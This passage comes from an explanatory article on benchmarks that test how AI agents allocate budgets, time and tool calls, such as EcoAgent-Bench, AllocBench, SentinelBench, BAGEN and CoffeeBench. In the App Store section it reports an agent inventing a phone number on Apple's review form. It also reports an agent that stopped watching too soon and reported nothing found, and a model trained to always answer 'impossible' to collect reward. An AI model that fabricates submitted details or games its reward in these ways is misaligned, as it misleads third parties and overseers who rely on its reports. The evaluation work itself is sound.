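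The average pass rate is misleading because spending is the right choice in more of the tasks than saving is. The script that always buys the expensive option passes 76.3% of all tasks. Wu, Gong and colleagues therefore split the tasks into an upgrade group (222 tasks about deep research and choice of model) and a saving group (82 tasks with cheap answers or false premises). They report the lower of the two pass rates as the "economic consistency" score, which an agent can't raise by always spending or always saving.

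| Agent | Upgrade group | Saving group | All tasks | Economic consistency | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script: always expensive | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% | 335 |
| Script: always cheap | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 |

Sonnet went over budget on 74% of the questions that a cheap search would have answered, and Gemini did so on 99%. GPT-5.4 spent little but often answered from memory or gave up, and it never bought deep research for any of the 115 questions that required it. Although its average cost was low, it spent about 2,500 units per success (average cost divided by pass rate), compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

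The scripts in the table serve as a check on the test. Their scores aren't comparable with the agents' because the scripts could read the correct answer once they reached the right step. They also suggest that the test is harsh. None of the four scripts in EcoAgent-Bench scored above 24% for economic consistency, even though one was designed to respect the budget. Sonnet's 7.3% is still poor, but less so than if 100% were easy to reach.

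EcoAgent-Bench also reports results for four coding agents that worked in a file system. The best of them, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, passed 54% of the upgrade group and 96% of the saving group, so it could answer both kinds of question. The results don't show whether it chose economically, because the researchers didn't record which priced actions these four agents took and instead estimated cost afterwards from running time and the number of files changed. Of the seven agents tested, only the three in the table provide evidence about spending.

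Wu, Gong and colleagues can also tell why a run failed. The agent may have chosen the wrong kind of action (selection loss), chosen well but still answered wrongly (execution loss), or found the right answer only after the money ran out. GPT-5.4 never used its search tool on the research questions, so a better one would not have helped.

### Moving the budget across a price

An agent can stay within a budget without taking it into account. To find out whether the budget affects its choices, a researcher can run the same tasks with budgets just below and just above the amount an important action requires. If the agent considers the budget, its choice should change when the budget becomes large enough for that action.

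Wu, Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units on the 115 questions that require deep research, which costs about 322 units. The two larger budgets made success possible, but GPT-5.4 bought deep research only once when its budget was 370 and three times when it was 644. It never did so when its budget was 202.

This probably wasn't a decision based on price, because GPT-5.4 called no tool at all in 64% to 79% of these runs. It therefore never got a search result showing that the cheap documents lacked the answer, which would have been a reason to use better ones. To isolate the response to the budget, a designer could start each run just after a cheap search has failed.

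The researchers also gave all three models budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units on the 72 questions with cheap answers, where the best policy is the same at every budget. Every model spent more as the budget grew, with Gemini's average rising from 116 to 248 units. Deep research costs 260 units, so only the highest budget could cover it. Gemini bought it once at each of the two lower budgets and 14 times at the highest. It therefore bought deep research mostly when it could afford it, even though these questions didn't need it.

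An evaluator needs both sweeps because an agent that always uses its whole budget would do well on the research questions, and an agent that ignores its budget could do well on the questions that need only a small budget.

### Building a tool as an investment

In AllocBench, the best policy is to build a reusable tool when a family of problems appears for the second time. The test's main contribution is a paired design, which presents the same decision in different forms. Wang and Xu generated 24 sequences of problems and turned each into four versions:

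- **Balls:** the agent sees coloured balls and decides whether to keep a colour, which also collects every later ball of that colour.
- **Claims:** the agent sees real numerical problems and claims or skips each type, without writing code.
- **Code:** to claim a type, the agent must write a function that solves it, although the score ignores whether the function works.
- **Scripts:** the agent writes real scripts, and the software tests them and runs them again on later problems.

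The families arrive in the same order in all four versions, so the best policy is the same. If a model waits with the balls but not with the scripts, its behaviour must depend on the form of the task. The table shows the share of each model's choices that it made the first time it saw a family, which is usually too early to choose.

| Model | Balls | Claims | Code | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
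| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Every model usually waited before acting in the ball version, but almost never did when it had to write scripts. In the ball version, Opus wrote that it was "still gathering information". In the script version, it announced a script for the first problem it saw and hardly mentioned its budget until the budget was nearly gone.

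In the intermediate versions, real mathematics made little difference to Haiku, Opus and GPT-5.4-mini, but having to write code made them hasty, even though code that didn't work would have scored the same. It is less clear where Sol's failure began. Its rate rose by 39 percentage points when it had to write code, and by another 61 in the full script version. Wang and Xu had decided in advance to look for the earliest jump of at least 30 points, but they place Sol's failure at the full script version. A separate criterion for the GPT models required a rate of at least 80%, which Sol reached only in that version.

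The percentages also don't show a different failure in GPT-5.4-mini. It wrote no script in 13 of the 24 script runs, so its 88% is based on only about 25 scripts. A rate of hasty choices should always be reported with the number of choices.

Wang and Xu call the models near-optimal in the ball version, although Sol achieved only 78.3% of the best score possible in hindsight. Sol scored as high as a statistical policy with the same information, so a large part of the 22% shortfall reflects missing information rather than bad decisions.

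Whether building immediately is a mistake also depends on what the agent knows. If every possible mix of common and rare families is equally likely, Wang and Xu calculate that building at the second appearance earns 37.0 points on average and building at the first earns 36.7, almost the same. In the sequences they actually used, three families dominate and a rare one always appears among the first three problems. On these, waiting for the second appearance earns 43.0 points and building at the first earns 34.6. An agent that builds immediately has therefore made a reasonable guess that scores poorly on these sequences. The inconsistency across the four versions is a stronger finding, because a model with one estimate of the odds should behave the same way in all of them.

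In a further experiment with Haiku, Wang and Xu deducted points for each tool and told the model how many. At 24 points per tool, building is almost never worthwhile, and the best possible result is close to zero. When Haiku had to write code, it still built at first sight 99% of the time, even though it knew the deduction, and it finished with an average of −38.5 points under the usual limit of three tools. In the abstract ball version it waited longer but still lost 33.4 points, because it bought something in every run when buying nothing would have been better. Its skill in that version was mainly in timing its purchases rather than in judging whether to buy at all.

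Wang and Xu then tried to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model that built too early even with the balls, to wait longer. Training on the ball game cut its rate of first-sight choices from 74% to 6%. The improvement carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but disappeared on numerical problems, even though these didn't require writing code. The model's share of the maximum score rose from 74.8% to 79.6% with the balls, but fell from 49.2% to 34.8% in the claims version. Because this was a single attempt on one small model, it shows only that such training can fail to transfer.

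The GPT models in AllocBench ran with reasoning switched off, because Wang and Xu's interface rejected tools when reasoning was on. The Claude models wrote out some deliberation in every version and still failed, which suggests that reasoning wouldn't fully solve the problem. But people usually run GPT agents with reasoning on, and Sol might not build every script at first sight in that setting.

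### Choosing which cases deserve a call

An agent often has a long list of similar cases and can afford to use a tool on only some of them. For real questions, nobody knows in advance where a web search will help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured this by having each model answer every question once without the tool and once with it. The gain from the tool on question $x$ is the difference between the two scores:

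$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{no tool}}(x)$$

With a budget of $K$ calls, the best policy uses them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive gains.

A web search sometimes lowers a model's score. When asked about "Sky Blue", the open model GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and received full marks for factual accuracy. After a web search, it wrote about Coventry City Football Club, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58.

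The study covers six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a web search tool and a calculator. In a third run, each model decided for itself when to use the tool. On 500 questions about names and terms from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose to search for 32% of the questions. The best policy would have scored 0.94 by searching for 39%. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but for the wrong questions. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when it had the choice and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it always searched.

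The 0.94 is probably too high a standard. The best policy picks the better of two answers after seeing both scores, and GPT-5.5's answers vary from one run to the next. Even a useless tool would therefore seem to help on some questions by luck, and the best policy's score would include all of those lucky gains. Running each condition several times and choosing questions by their average gain would reduce the problem.

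To measure whether models spent limited calls on the right questions, Wu, Lee and colleagues used NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from research on search engines. It rates how well a ranking puts the most valuable items first. Each item has a relevance $r$, and items further down the list count for less:

$$\text{DCG@}K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}K = \frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{DCG@}K \text{ of the best ranking}}$$

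Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$. The study sets relevance by ranking the gains, so that the question with the smallest gain gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on.

In an invented example, questions A, B and C have gains of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, and relevances of 3, 2 and 1. An agent has a budget of two searches. Each relevance is divided by $\log_2 2 = 1$ for the first search or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ for the second. The best ranking starts with A and B and scores 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26. If the agent searches for C and then A, it scores 1/1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89, and its NDCG is 2.89/4.26 = 0.68.

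Choosing two of the three questions at random would score 0.77 on average, which is higher than the agent's score. The search for C earned a point even though it was harmful, because the ranks are always positive. With 500 questions and a small budget, random choice scores about 0.5, so an NDCG is hard to interpret without the random score. The score also depends on order. If the agent had searched for A before C, it would have scored 0.85 for the same two searches and the same total gain. The total gain measures what the choices were worth, and in this example it is 0.5 out of a possible 0.9.

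Wu, Lee and colleagues found that the models' choices agreed only weakly with the best ranking. With very small budgets, three of the open models could sometimes pick out the most valuable question, but their scores fell sharply as the number of permitted calls grew. The comparison is demanding because the models saw the questions one at a time, while the best policy saw all 500 at once. If a model made too many calls, the researchers counted only the earliest ones. A model that searches for everything therefore gets credit for whichever questions come first, which is close to a random selection.

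The models also went over budget. Each had $10,000 for 500 questions, and the researchers varied the price of a search. At $50 per search, for example, a model could afford 200 searches. In one version, the instructions gave the number of searches left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still exceeded the limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to it, while Gemma 3 27B and another Qwen model often exceeded it even at prices above $50.

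In another version, the cost was only implied. The instructions gave the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, and left the model to work out how many remained. None of the models tested kept its searches under control. The calculation is one multiplication, one subtraction and one division, so the likelier explanation is that they didn't do it rather than that they couldn't. For anyone deploying an agent, the simplest precaution is to have the scaffold count the calls and refuse any over the limit. That prevents overspending, although it doesn't improve the choice of questions. (Another 2026 benchmark, BAGEN, tests whether agents can estimate their remaining budget during a task.)

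The models seem to hold useful information that they don't act on. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activations and predict whether it would answer badly without help. When the classifier allocated searches to 40% of the chat-log questions, one Qwen model's score rose from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71, but on a different set of user questions, the method lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.53. Predicting whether a search would improve the answer was harder, because that depends on what the search returns.

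Measured values can also show how an agent should divide a budget when the effort given to each problem can vary. In *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), several problems share one allowance of tokens or actions. The benchmark calculates the best division from the model's results on each problem alone, with different numbers of tokens or actions. The gap between the score expected from that division and the model's actual score estimates how much the model could gain by dividing the allowance better. This is only an estimate, because a model may perform differently when it works on several problems in one session than when it works on each separately.

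### Dividing effort between two goals

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's *BioBlue* (2025) tested whether language models could keep two goals in balance over a long run. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models do. The task is still useful because it is simple enough for a person to calculate the best policy by hand.

The model can divide up to ten units between two goals on each of 100 turns. The goals start with totals of 110 and 120. Raising a goal's total from $T$ to $T'$ earns $\log_{1.01} T' - \log_{1.01} T$ points, so each added unit earns fewer points as the total grows, falling from about 0.91 at a total of 110 to 0.10 at 1,000. A separate penalty grows with the difference between the two totals.

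The best policy is to give each unit to the goal with the lower total. The model should spend its first ten units on the smaller goal, which makes the two equal, and then give five to each on every turn. Both goals finish at 615, which earns 337 points under the benchmark's formula, with no penalty.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its units fairly evenly at first, then moved towards the first goal. From turn 11 it gave that goal all ten units every turn, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Without the penalty for imbalance, this would have earned 254 points, or 75% of the best result. But on the last turn alone, the model lost 460 points to the penalty and gained about 0.9 from its ten units. The same units would have earned 6.3 points on the neglected goal. The model received each reward and penalty as a separate number after every turn, so it had the information it needed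 to correct itself.

A hint that balance was necessary improved performance but didn't prevent the failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started by giving each goal five units, then moved one unit per turn from the first goal to the second until the second received everything. It kept this allocation for the remaining 95 turns.

Another run shows why an evaluator should calculate the loss as well as describe the pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 and finished with totals of 659 and 571. Pihlakas and Kuriakose correctly list this as a needless preference for one goal, but excluding the penalty, the model earned 336.7 of a possible 337.2 points. Because returns diminish smoothly, a slightly uneven split loses almost nothing, while giving everything to one goal loses a quarter of the total.

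The same models could usually keep a single quantity near a target. With two quantities to control, GPT-4o mini once held one close to its target while pushing the other almost 11,000 units above a target of 100, so having several goals to track seems to have been part of the difficulty. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times per model, and some runs succeeded throughout. They report selected failures rather than averages, so we can't tell how common these collapses were. Repeating the test on current models would cost very little.

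### Choosing a test

The right test design depends on the decision the agent will face. If it will choose between cheap and expensive tools, a pair of budget sweeps like those in EcoAgent-Bench shows whether it spends according to need. For an agent that works through a queue, such as customer complaints, an evaluator can run a sample of real cases with and without the expensive step, as in *To Call or Not to Call*. Running each case both ways at least doubles the cost of the sample, and the evaluator needs several repeats to separate real gains from luck. The balancing test suits an agent that will have several continuing goals, and AllocBench suits one that can put in effort now to save effort later.

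AllocBench also gives a reason to test an agent under the conditions in which it will work. Someone who had tested Opus 4.8 only with coloured balls would have concluded that it invests patiently. Anyone who claims that a model "can manage a budget" should therefore specify the task and whether the model had to do the work as well as choose it.

Every test design needs simple policies for comparison: always spend, never spend and choose at random. Without them, EcoAgent-Bench's 76.3% would look like good judgement.

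All these tests leave out the hardest part of an open-ended goal, because the designer has already listed the options and decided what counts as valuable. EcoAgent-Bench gives the agent a price list, and BioBlue reports the reward after every turn. AllocBench hides how common each problem family is, but the agent still knows that every solved problem is worth one point. When o3 spent days trying to restore a spreadsheet row in the Village, it had no list showing that the row was worth almost nothing and running the tests was worth a great deal.

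A good score on these tests therefore shows that an agent can use the prices and values it is given, but not that it can work them out itself. A bad score is more informative, since an agent that ignores a stated price is unlikely to do better when it has to guess one. This inference is still uncertain, because AllocBench shows that a model's choices can change considerably with the wording of the task.

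## Testing when an agent should wait, check or give up

An agent has to decide how often to check for news it is waiting for and when to abandon an attempt that is going badly. These decisions need their own tests because an agent can choose the right task and still waste most of its budget through bad timing.

### Ten days of waiting for Apple

The App Store run is a well-documented case of an agent spending money while it waited. Kapoor and colleagues call it CRUX #1, the first in a planned series of open-world evaluations. They wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so they asked for only a simple app. Preparing the virtual Mac, the accounts and the logging took about eight hours of staff time and $50, and the researchers did two dry runs without submitting anything. They told the agent it was in an evaluation and would be judged on avoidable requests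 for human help.

People intervened five times during the run, but four of those were due to Apple's rules, the experimenters' approval step or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth happened because the agent, while monitoring the review, lost track of login details it already had and asked for help. It then found a stored key and resumed its checks. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs. Apple approved the app, although its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has formatting errors.

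The checks for Apple's decision initially cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over the ten days. The agent switched to cheaper checks partway through, so the total was about $975. Nobody prompted the agent to switch, so this is the best evidence in the run about its own judgement, and it is favourable.

The agent spent 97.5% of the money on waiting, but this is much weaker evidence, because the experimenters had set the checking interval and the agent achieved its goal. The percentage also depends on how much the app cost to build. If building it had cost $975, the same ten days of checks would have been only half the total. A more useful measure is how much money a better way of waiting would have saved, and Kapoor and colleagues think the run could have been far cheaper.

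### The best checking interval

Frequent checks cost money, and infrequent ones mean that the agent learns the news late. Let $c$ be the cost of one check, $W$ the number of hours the agent waits, $d$ the cost of each hour by which it learns the news late, and $T$ the number of hours between checks. The agent makes $W/T$ checks. If the news is equally likely to arrive at any moment between two checks, the agent learns of it $T/2$ hours late on average. The total expected cost is

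$$C(T) = \frac{cW}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{cW}{T^2} + \frac{d}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2cW}{d}}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that a check costs $0.50, the wait lasts 240 hours and each hour of delay costs $10. The best interval between checks is $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9 hours, and the total cost is about $49, half for checks and half for delay. An agent that checks every ten minutes has a total cost of about $721, of which $720 is for checks.

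An agent doesn't need to find the exact interval between checks. If it waits twice as long as it should, or half as long, its loss rises by only 25%. It usually can't know $W$ in advance, but a rough guess is enough, because a guess four times too high only doubles the interval.

The formula can also give the hourly cost of delay at which a chosen interval would be best. After the agent in the App Store run had cut its costs, it spent $3 an hour on 12 checks, or $0.25 per check. At that price, over a ten-day wait, a five-minute interval would be best only if an hour's delay cost about $17,000. OpenClaw's default of 30 minutes would be best only if it cost $480. Neither figure is plausible for a breathing-exercise app, so the experimenters' five-minute interval was far too short.

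Any measure of a check's downsides should include the value of whatever else the agent could have done in that time. That was probably the larger downside when GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history during the fundraiser.

The formula assumes that every hour of delay is equally harmful, so it doesn't suit an offer that expires at noon. It also assumes that news is equally likely to arrive at any point during the wait. If Apple never answers within a day, the agent should make no checks on the first day.

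### SentinelBench: watching a page that changes

In the App Store run, the experimenters set the interval and only one agent took part. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests waiting under controlled conditions, using 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications, such as an email client and a stock-trading site. A script changes the pages over time, so emails arrive and prices move whatever the agent does. In one task, the agent watches a jobs page, applies for any new job that mentions the software Kubernetes, and tells the user. The event it is waiting for happens at a random moment within ten minutes, and the agent finishes by filling in a contact form.

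In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to notice an event and report it. In 42 active tasks, it also has to do something, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes if it has reported nothing when time runs out. Without these 20 tasks, an agent could pass every passive task by claiming success just before the end.

The benchmark measures success rate, cost and reaction time, which is the delay between the event and the agent's report. An agent that never reports anything would pass the 20 tasks in which nothing happens, and one that always reports at the last moment would pass 38 tasks. GPT-4o, an older model, passed 46 in one setup, including all 20 in which nothing happens. But it passed only about half of the passive tasks, so it may have passed those 20 because it often overlooks events rather than because it is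 patient.

The researchers gave each model one of two waiting tools. The first, sleep, lets the model choose how many seconds to pause before looking at the page again. The second, wait_for, lets the model describe the event it is waiting for. The software then compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second and calls the model only when something has changed, so checking an unchanged page uses almost no resources. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, including a second experiment that extended the tasks to 40 minutes.

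| Longest task and tool | Tasks passed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
| 10 minutes, wait_for | 75% | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| 40 minutes, sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 39 seconds |
| 40 minutes, wait_for | 69% | $0.48 | 55 seconds |

Agents with the sleep tool usually paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. The models chose these pauses themselves, unlike the five-minute interval in the App Store run, so the pauses are evidence about the models' judgement. In the 40-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 cost $4.17 more with sleep than with wait_for and reacted 16 seconds sooner. The faster reaction would be worth the money only if an hour's delay cost more than $900. This figure is rough because the costs cover all tasks, while the reaction times cover only successful ones. The model also had to guess how urgent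 each task was, and in some tasks it was told to report "the moment" something happened.

GPT-5.4 also stopped watching too soon. With sleep, it passed 14 of the 20 tasks in which nothing happens, compared with 19 with wait_for. In some of the failures, it filled in the contact form to say that it had looked and not found the message. It seems to have treated a request to keep watch as a question to answer once. Most of its failures with sleep in the 40-minute tasks came from stopping too soon. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, say that current agents typically either check obsessively or give up after a few attempts.

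All three models, however, passed fewer active tasks with the wait_for tool than with sleep. GPT-5.4 passed 21 instead of 25, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, passed 10 instead of 15. This is probably because the tool watches the text of one page, while the information in active tasks often appears only after a click. Differences of four or five tasks could also be due to chance, since Maldaner and colleagues report only one set of results for each combination of model and tool.

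Most of the events in SentinelBench leave a lasting trace, so an agent that looks late can still find the email or the job advertisement. The researchers say future versions might include brief opportunities, such as a share price that dips and recovers. The agent also has no other work to do, so the benchmark can't show whether it would use a wait productively. An agent prone to idle drift could do well on the 20 tasks in which nothing happens.

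### When to abandon an attempt

In 2025, Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing a Pokémon game. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it was stuck in one area for about 80 hours. By the 79th hour, the first 78 should no longer have mattered to its decision, because it could not get them back. An agent should continue an attempt as long as

$$pV > r$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attempt will still succeed, $V$ is the value of success, and $r$ is the value that the remaining effort would produce if the agent spent it on something else. To apply this rule, the agent has to estimate how much more the attempt will cost and whether it can still succeed.

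In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well five models make these two estimates. The models first worked on four kinds of task:

- **Sokoban:** a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- **Search-R1:** questions that require several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench:** repairs to real software.
- **Warehouse:** a simulated supply business with limits on time, storage and spending.

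The researchers recorded each run without enforcing the limit. They then replayed the record to the same model, stopped after each turn, and asked how much more of the budget it would need to finish. The model had to answer with a range or declare the task impossible. (On SWE-bench, they asked only at a sample of turns.)

For a run that eventually succeeded, let $R$ be the amount it actually still needed and $[L, H]$ the model's range. The score is

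$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a run still needed 1,000 tokens. A range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 1,050 to 1,100 scores nothing because it misses the true figure, and a range of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing because its width equals the true figure. Declaring the task impossible also scores nothing.

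A wide range is more likely to contain the true figure, so the share of ranges that contain it can be misleading on its own. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true figure 44% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7's 30%, but Opus had the higher average score (0.160 against 0.115, both low) because its ranges were narrower. Lin and colleagues also report that in all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

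In Warehouse, the researchers compared the models' estimates with a simple projection, which multiplied the average use per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually beat this projection when estimating storage, but often did no better when estimating spending. For some budgets, a developer could therefore use the projection instead of the model's estimate.

The models also recognised failure late. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay is unavoidable. Opus completed 72% of its SWE-bench tasks, so "feasible" was the best guess at the start of every task, including those that later failed. The benchmark also counts a task as impossible if the run failed, even if a change of approach could have saved the run. Calling a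 task feasible late in a failed run is better evidence of a problem, because by then the model had seen most of the failed attempt.

### What early stopping saves and loses

A scaffold could use these estimates by ending a run the first time the model labels it impossible. This saves the rest of the budget if the run would have failed, but is a false abort if it would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues calculated both effects from the recorded runs.

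| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False-abort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Lin and colleagues report that the rule lowers the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and consider this loss small compared with the savings. But the false-abort rates in the table are shares of individual estimates, not runs, and a single wrong "impossible" ends a run. Nearly all the false aborts came from Warehouse, where GPT-5.2 made 176. Each run there had only ten estimates, so the rule would have ended at least 18 of the 64 runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

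On SWE-bench, no model made a false abort, and the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen to 51% for Gemini. This is more encouraging for people who use coding agents, but the researchers sampled only about eight estimates per run, while the average run lasted 12 to 63 turns, depending on the model. An agent that made an estimate after every turn would have more chances to stop wrongly.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose that each attempt costs $2, half of all attempts fail, and stopping early saves 60% of the cost of the failures. The average saving is $0.60 per attempt. If the rule also ends 4% of all attempts that would have succeeded, it loses 4% of the value of a success each time. The two are equal when a success is worth $15. Above that, the rule loses money, unless the agent can cheaply try again. (This ignores the small amount saved on the attempts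 that the rule ends by mistake.)

The real savings would also be smaller than those in the table, because asking a model for an estimate uses tokens. The researchers used replays to keep those tokens separate, so they didn't test agents that estimate and stop during live work. Such a test would need to count the tokens used for estimates and let the agent put the tokens it saves towards another task.

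### Training a model to estimate its budget

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make these estimates for a simpler version of Sokoban. Half of the test cases were feasible. Before this training, the model judged feasibility correctly in only 25.5% of cases, which is worse than guessing. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with the correct answers, it was right about 90% of the time.

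The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn the answer format. The low starting score fits this, because a model that understood the format could get 50% by always giving the same answer. But the model may instead have learned signs of failure that are specific to Sokoban. Two other small models trained on Sokoban kept only 17% and 36% of their scores when the researchers tested them on Search-R1, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the task.

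Ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing the model the correct one, raised this to 47% in one version. The score favours narrow ranges, so the best-scoring version was a different one, whose ranges contained the true figure only 28% of the time. Someone who needs to set aside enough money for a job might prefer a model trained to give ranges of 1,000 tokens either side, which scored poorly but contained the true figure about 90% of the time or more.

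Reinforcement learning failed completely when the model had not been fine-tuned first. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time because that earned more reward than its original answers. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, and a range that contained the true figure could earn up to 1.8. The untrained model rarely produced such a range, so it averaged only 0.021 points per case. Answering "impossible" every time was correct in half the cases and averaged 0.1 points, almost five times as much. A developer who rewards an agent for abandoning hopeless tasks therefore needs to check that it still attempts the feasible ones.

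## Simulated businesses as tests of prioritisation

A simulated business gives an agent more freedom than the tests in the last two sections and produces a clearer score than an AI Village goal. The agent must maximise one number, usually profit or final cash, and decides what to do each day. The designer can limit the agent's actions so that checking messages leaves less time to trade. Researchers can also rerun the same simulated period with another model or a simple rule making the decisions.

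Researchers usually don't know the best possible result, because there are too many possible strategies and other agents may run some of the firms. So they compare an agent's score with rough estimates of the best result, or with the scores of fixed rules or human players.

### Twenty actions a day

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model runs one of the roasters for 90 days, buying green beans from the farmers and selling roasted coffee to the retailers, who sell it to simulated consumers. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms. The score is the roaster's net income.

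The working day lasts from 09:00 to 19:00, and almost every command takes 30 simulated minutes, whether it buys beans, pays an invoice or reads a message. An agent therefore has at most 20 actions a day, or 1,800 in the whole run. It can end the day early without penalty. The roaster starts with $7,000, can store 120 kg, and can roast 50 kg of beans a day.

The market includes several hidden trade-offs. One farmer's beans cost 15% less to produce, but that farmer often delivers late or sends less than was ordered, which an agent can learn only by trading with them. The rules list a festival on days 40 to 53 but omit that it quadruples demand. A roaster can also pay $2,500 to raise its daily roasting limit. GPT-6 Astra bought this upgrade in one of its three runs, and no other model bought it. Declining it was probably right, because a roaster that bought half of all the farms' beans would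 process about 3,400 kg during the run, and the standard limit allows 4,500 kg over the same period.

The table shows the results of the current version, from November 2026, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The figures are averages over three runs, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation of net income. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the coffee.

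| Roaster run by | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin | Actions | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 ± 3,541 | $35,560 | 52% | 856 | 531 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 ± 773 | $45,778 | 40% | 1,071 | 396 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 ± 1,424 | $37,276 | 24% | 1,211 | 1,123 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 ± 863 | $28,272 | 29% | 772 | 950 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 ± 583 | $22,823 | 28% | 968 | 1,025 |
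| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 ± 869 | $24,872 | 23% | 633 | 736 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 ± 24 | $32,338 | 18% | 953 | 1,078 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 ± 1,021 | $23,125 | 8% | 766 | 831 |
| Fixed rule | $3,163 ± 3,475 | | | | |
| Doing nothing | −$2,806 ± 0 | $0 | | 0 | |

The do-nothing roaster loses $2,700 in daily running costs and about $176 when its starting stock spoils, and earns about $70 in interest. Its net result of −$2,806 is the natural baseline for judging the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost money, but it still finished about $2,600 ahead of the do-nothing roaster. The fixed rule follows a set policy for stock and prices and never sends a message. Three of the eight models earned less on average than this rule, but the rule's results varied so much that the comparison is uncertain.

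For an upper reference point, Sugiura and colleagues suppose that the two roasters split all the farms' beans equally, the farmers sell at cost, nothing spoils, and retailers pay half of the most that consumers would pay. The roaster then sells 704 kg of specialty coffee at $40 and 2,188 kg of ordinary coffee at $15:

$$704 \times 40 + 2{,}188 \times 15 = \$60{,}980$$

Subtracting $24,921 for beans and roasting and $2,700 for running costs leaves about $33,400. Sonnet reached 48% of that, and six of the eight models reached less than a fifth. The gap of about $17,500 is only a rough estimate of Sonnet's regret. The $33,400 could be too high because the researchers didn't check whether consumers would buy that much coffee. A roaster that captured more than half of the beans could also, in principle, exceed it.

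### What the agents did with their actions

Sugiura and colleagues counted every command and found that about 41% of Sonnet's only looked something up, such as open listings or the bills it owed, compared with about 32% for Astra and Opus and 28% for Haiku 5.5. Sonnet was the most profitable model, but an evaluator who treated checking as wasted effort would conclude that it had the worst priorities.

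Checking the listings again rarely displaced a sale, because the agents usually ended the day with unused actions. Sonnet used fewer than 10 of its 20 daily actions on average, and even Opus, the busiest model, used between 13 and 14. The limit may still have mattered on busy days, which the averages don't show. Cash, storage and the supply of beans were probably tighter constraints. In its notes for day 14 of one run, Opus expected to have only about $550 on day 19, so it decided to stop paying invoices early.

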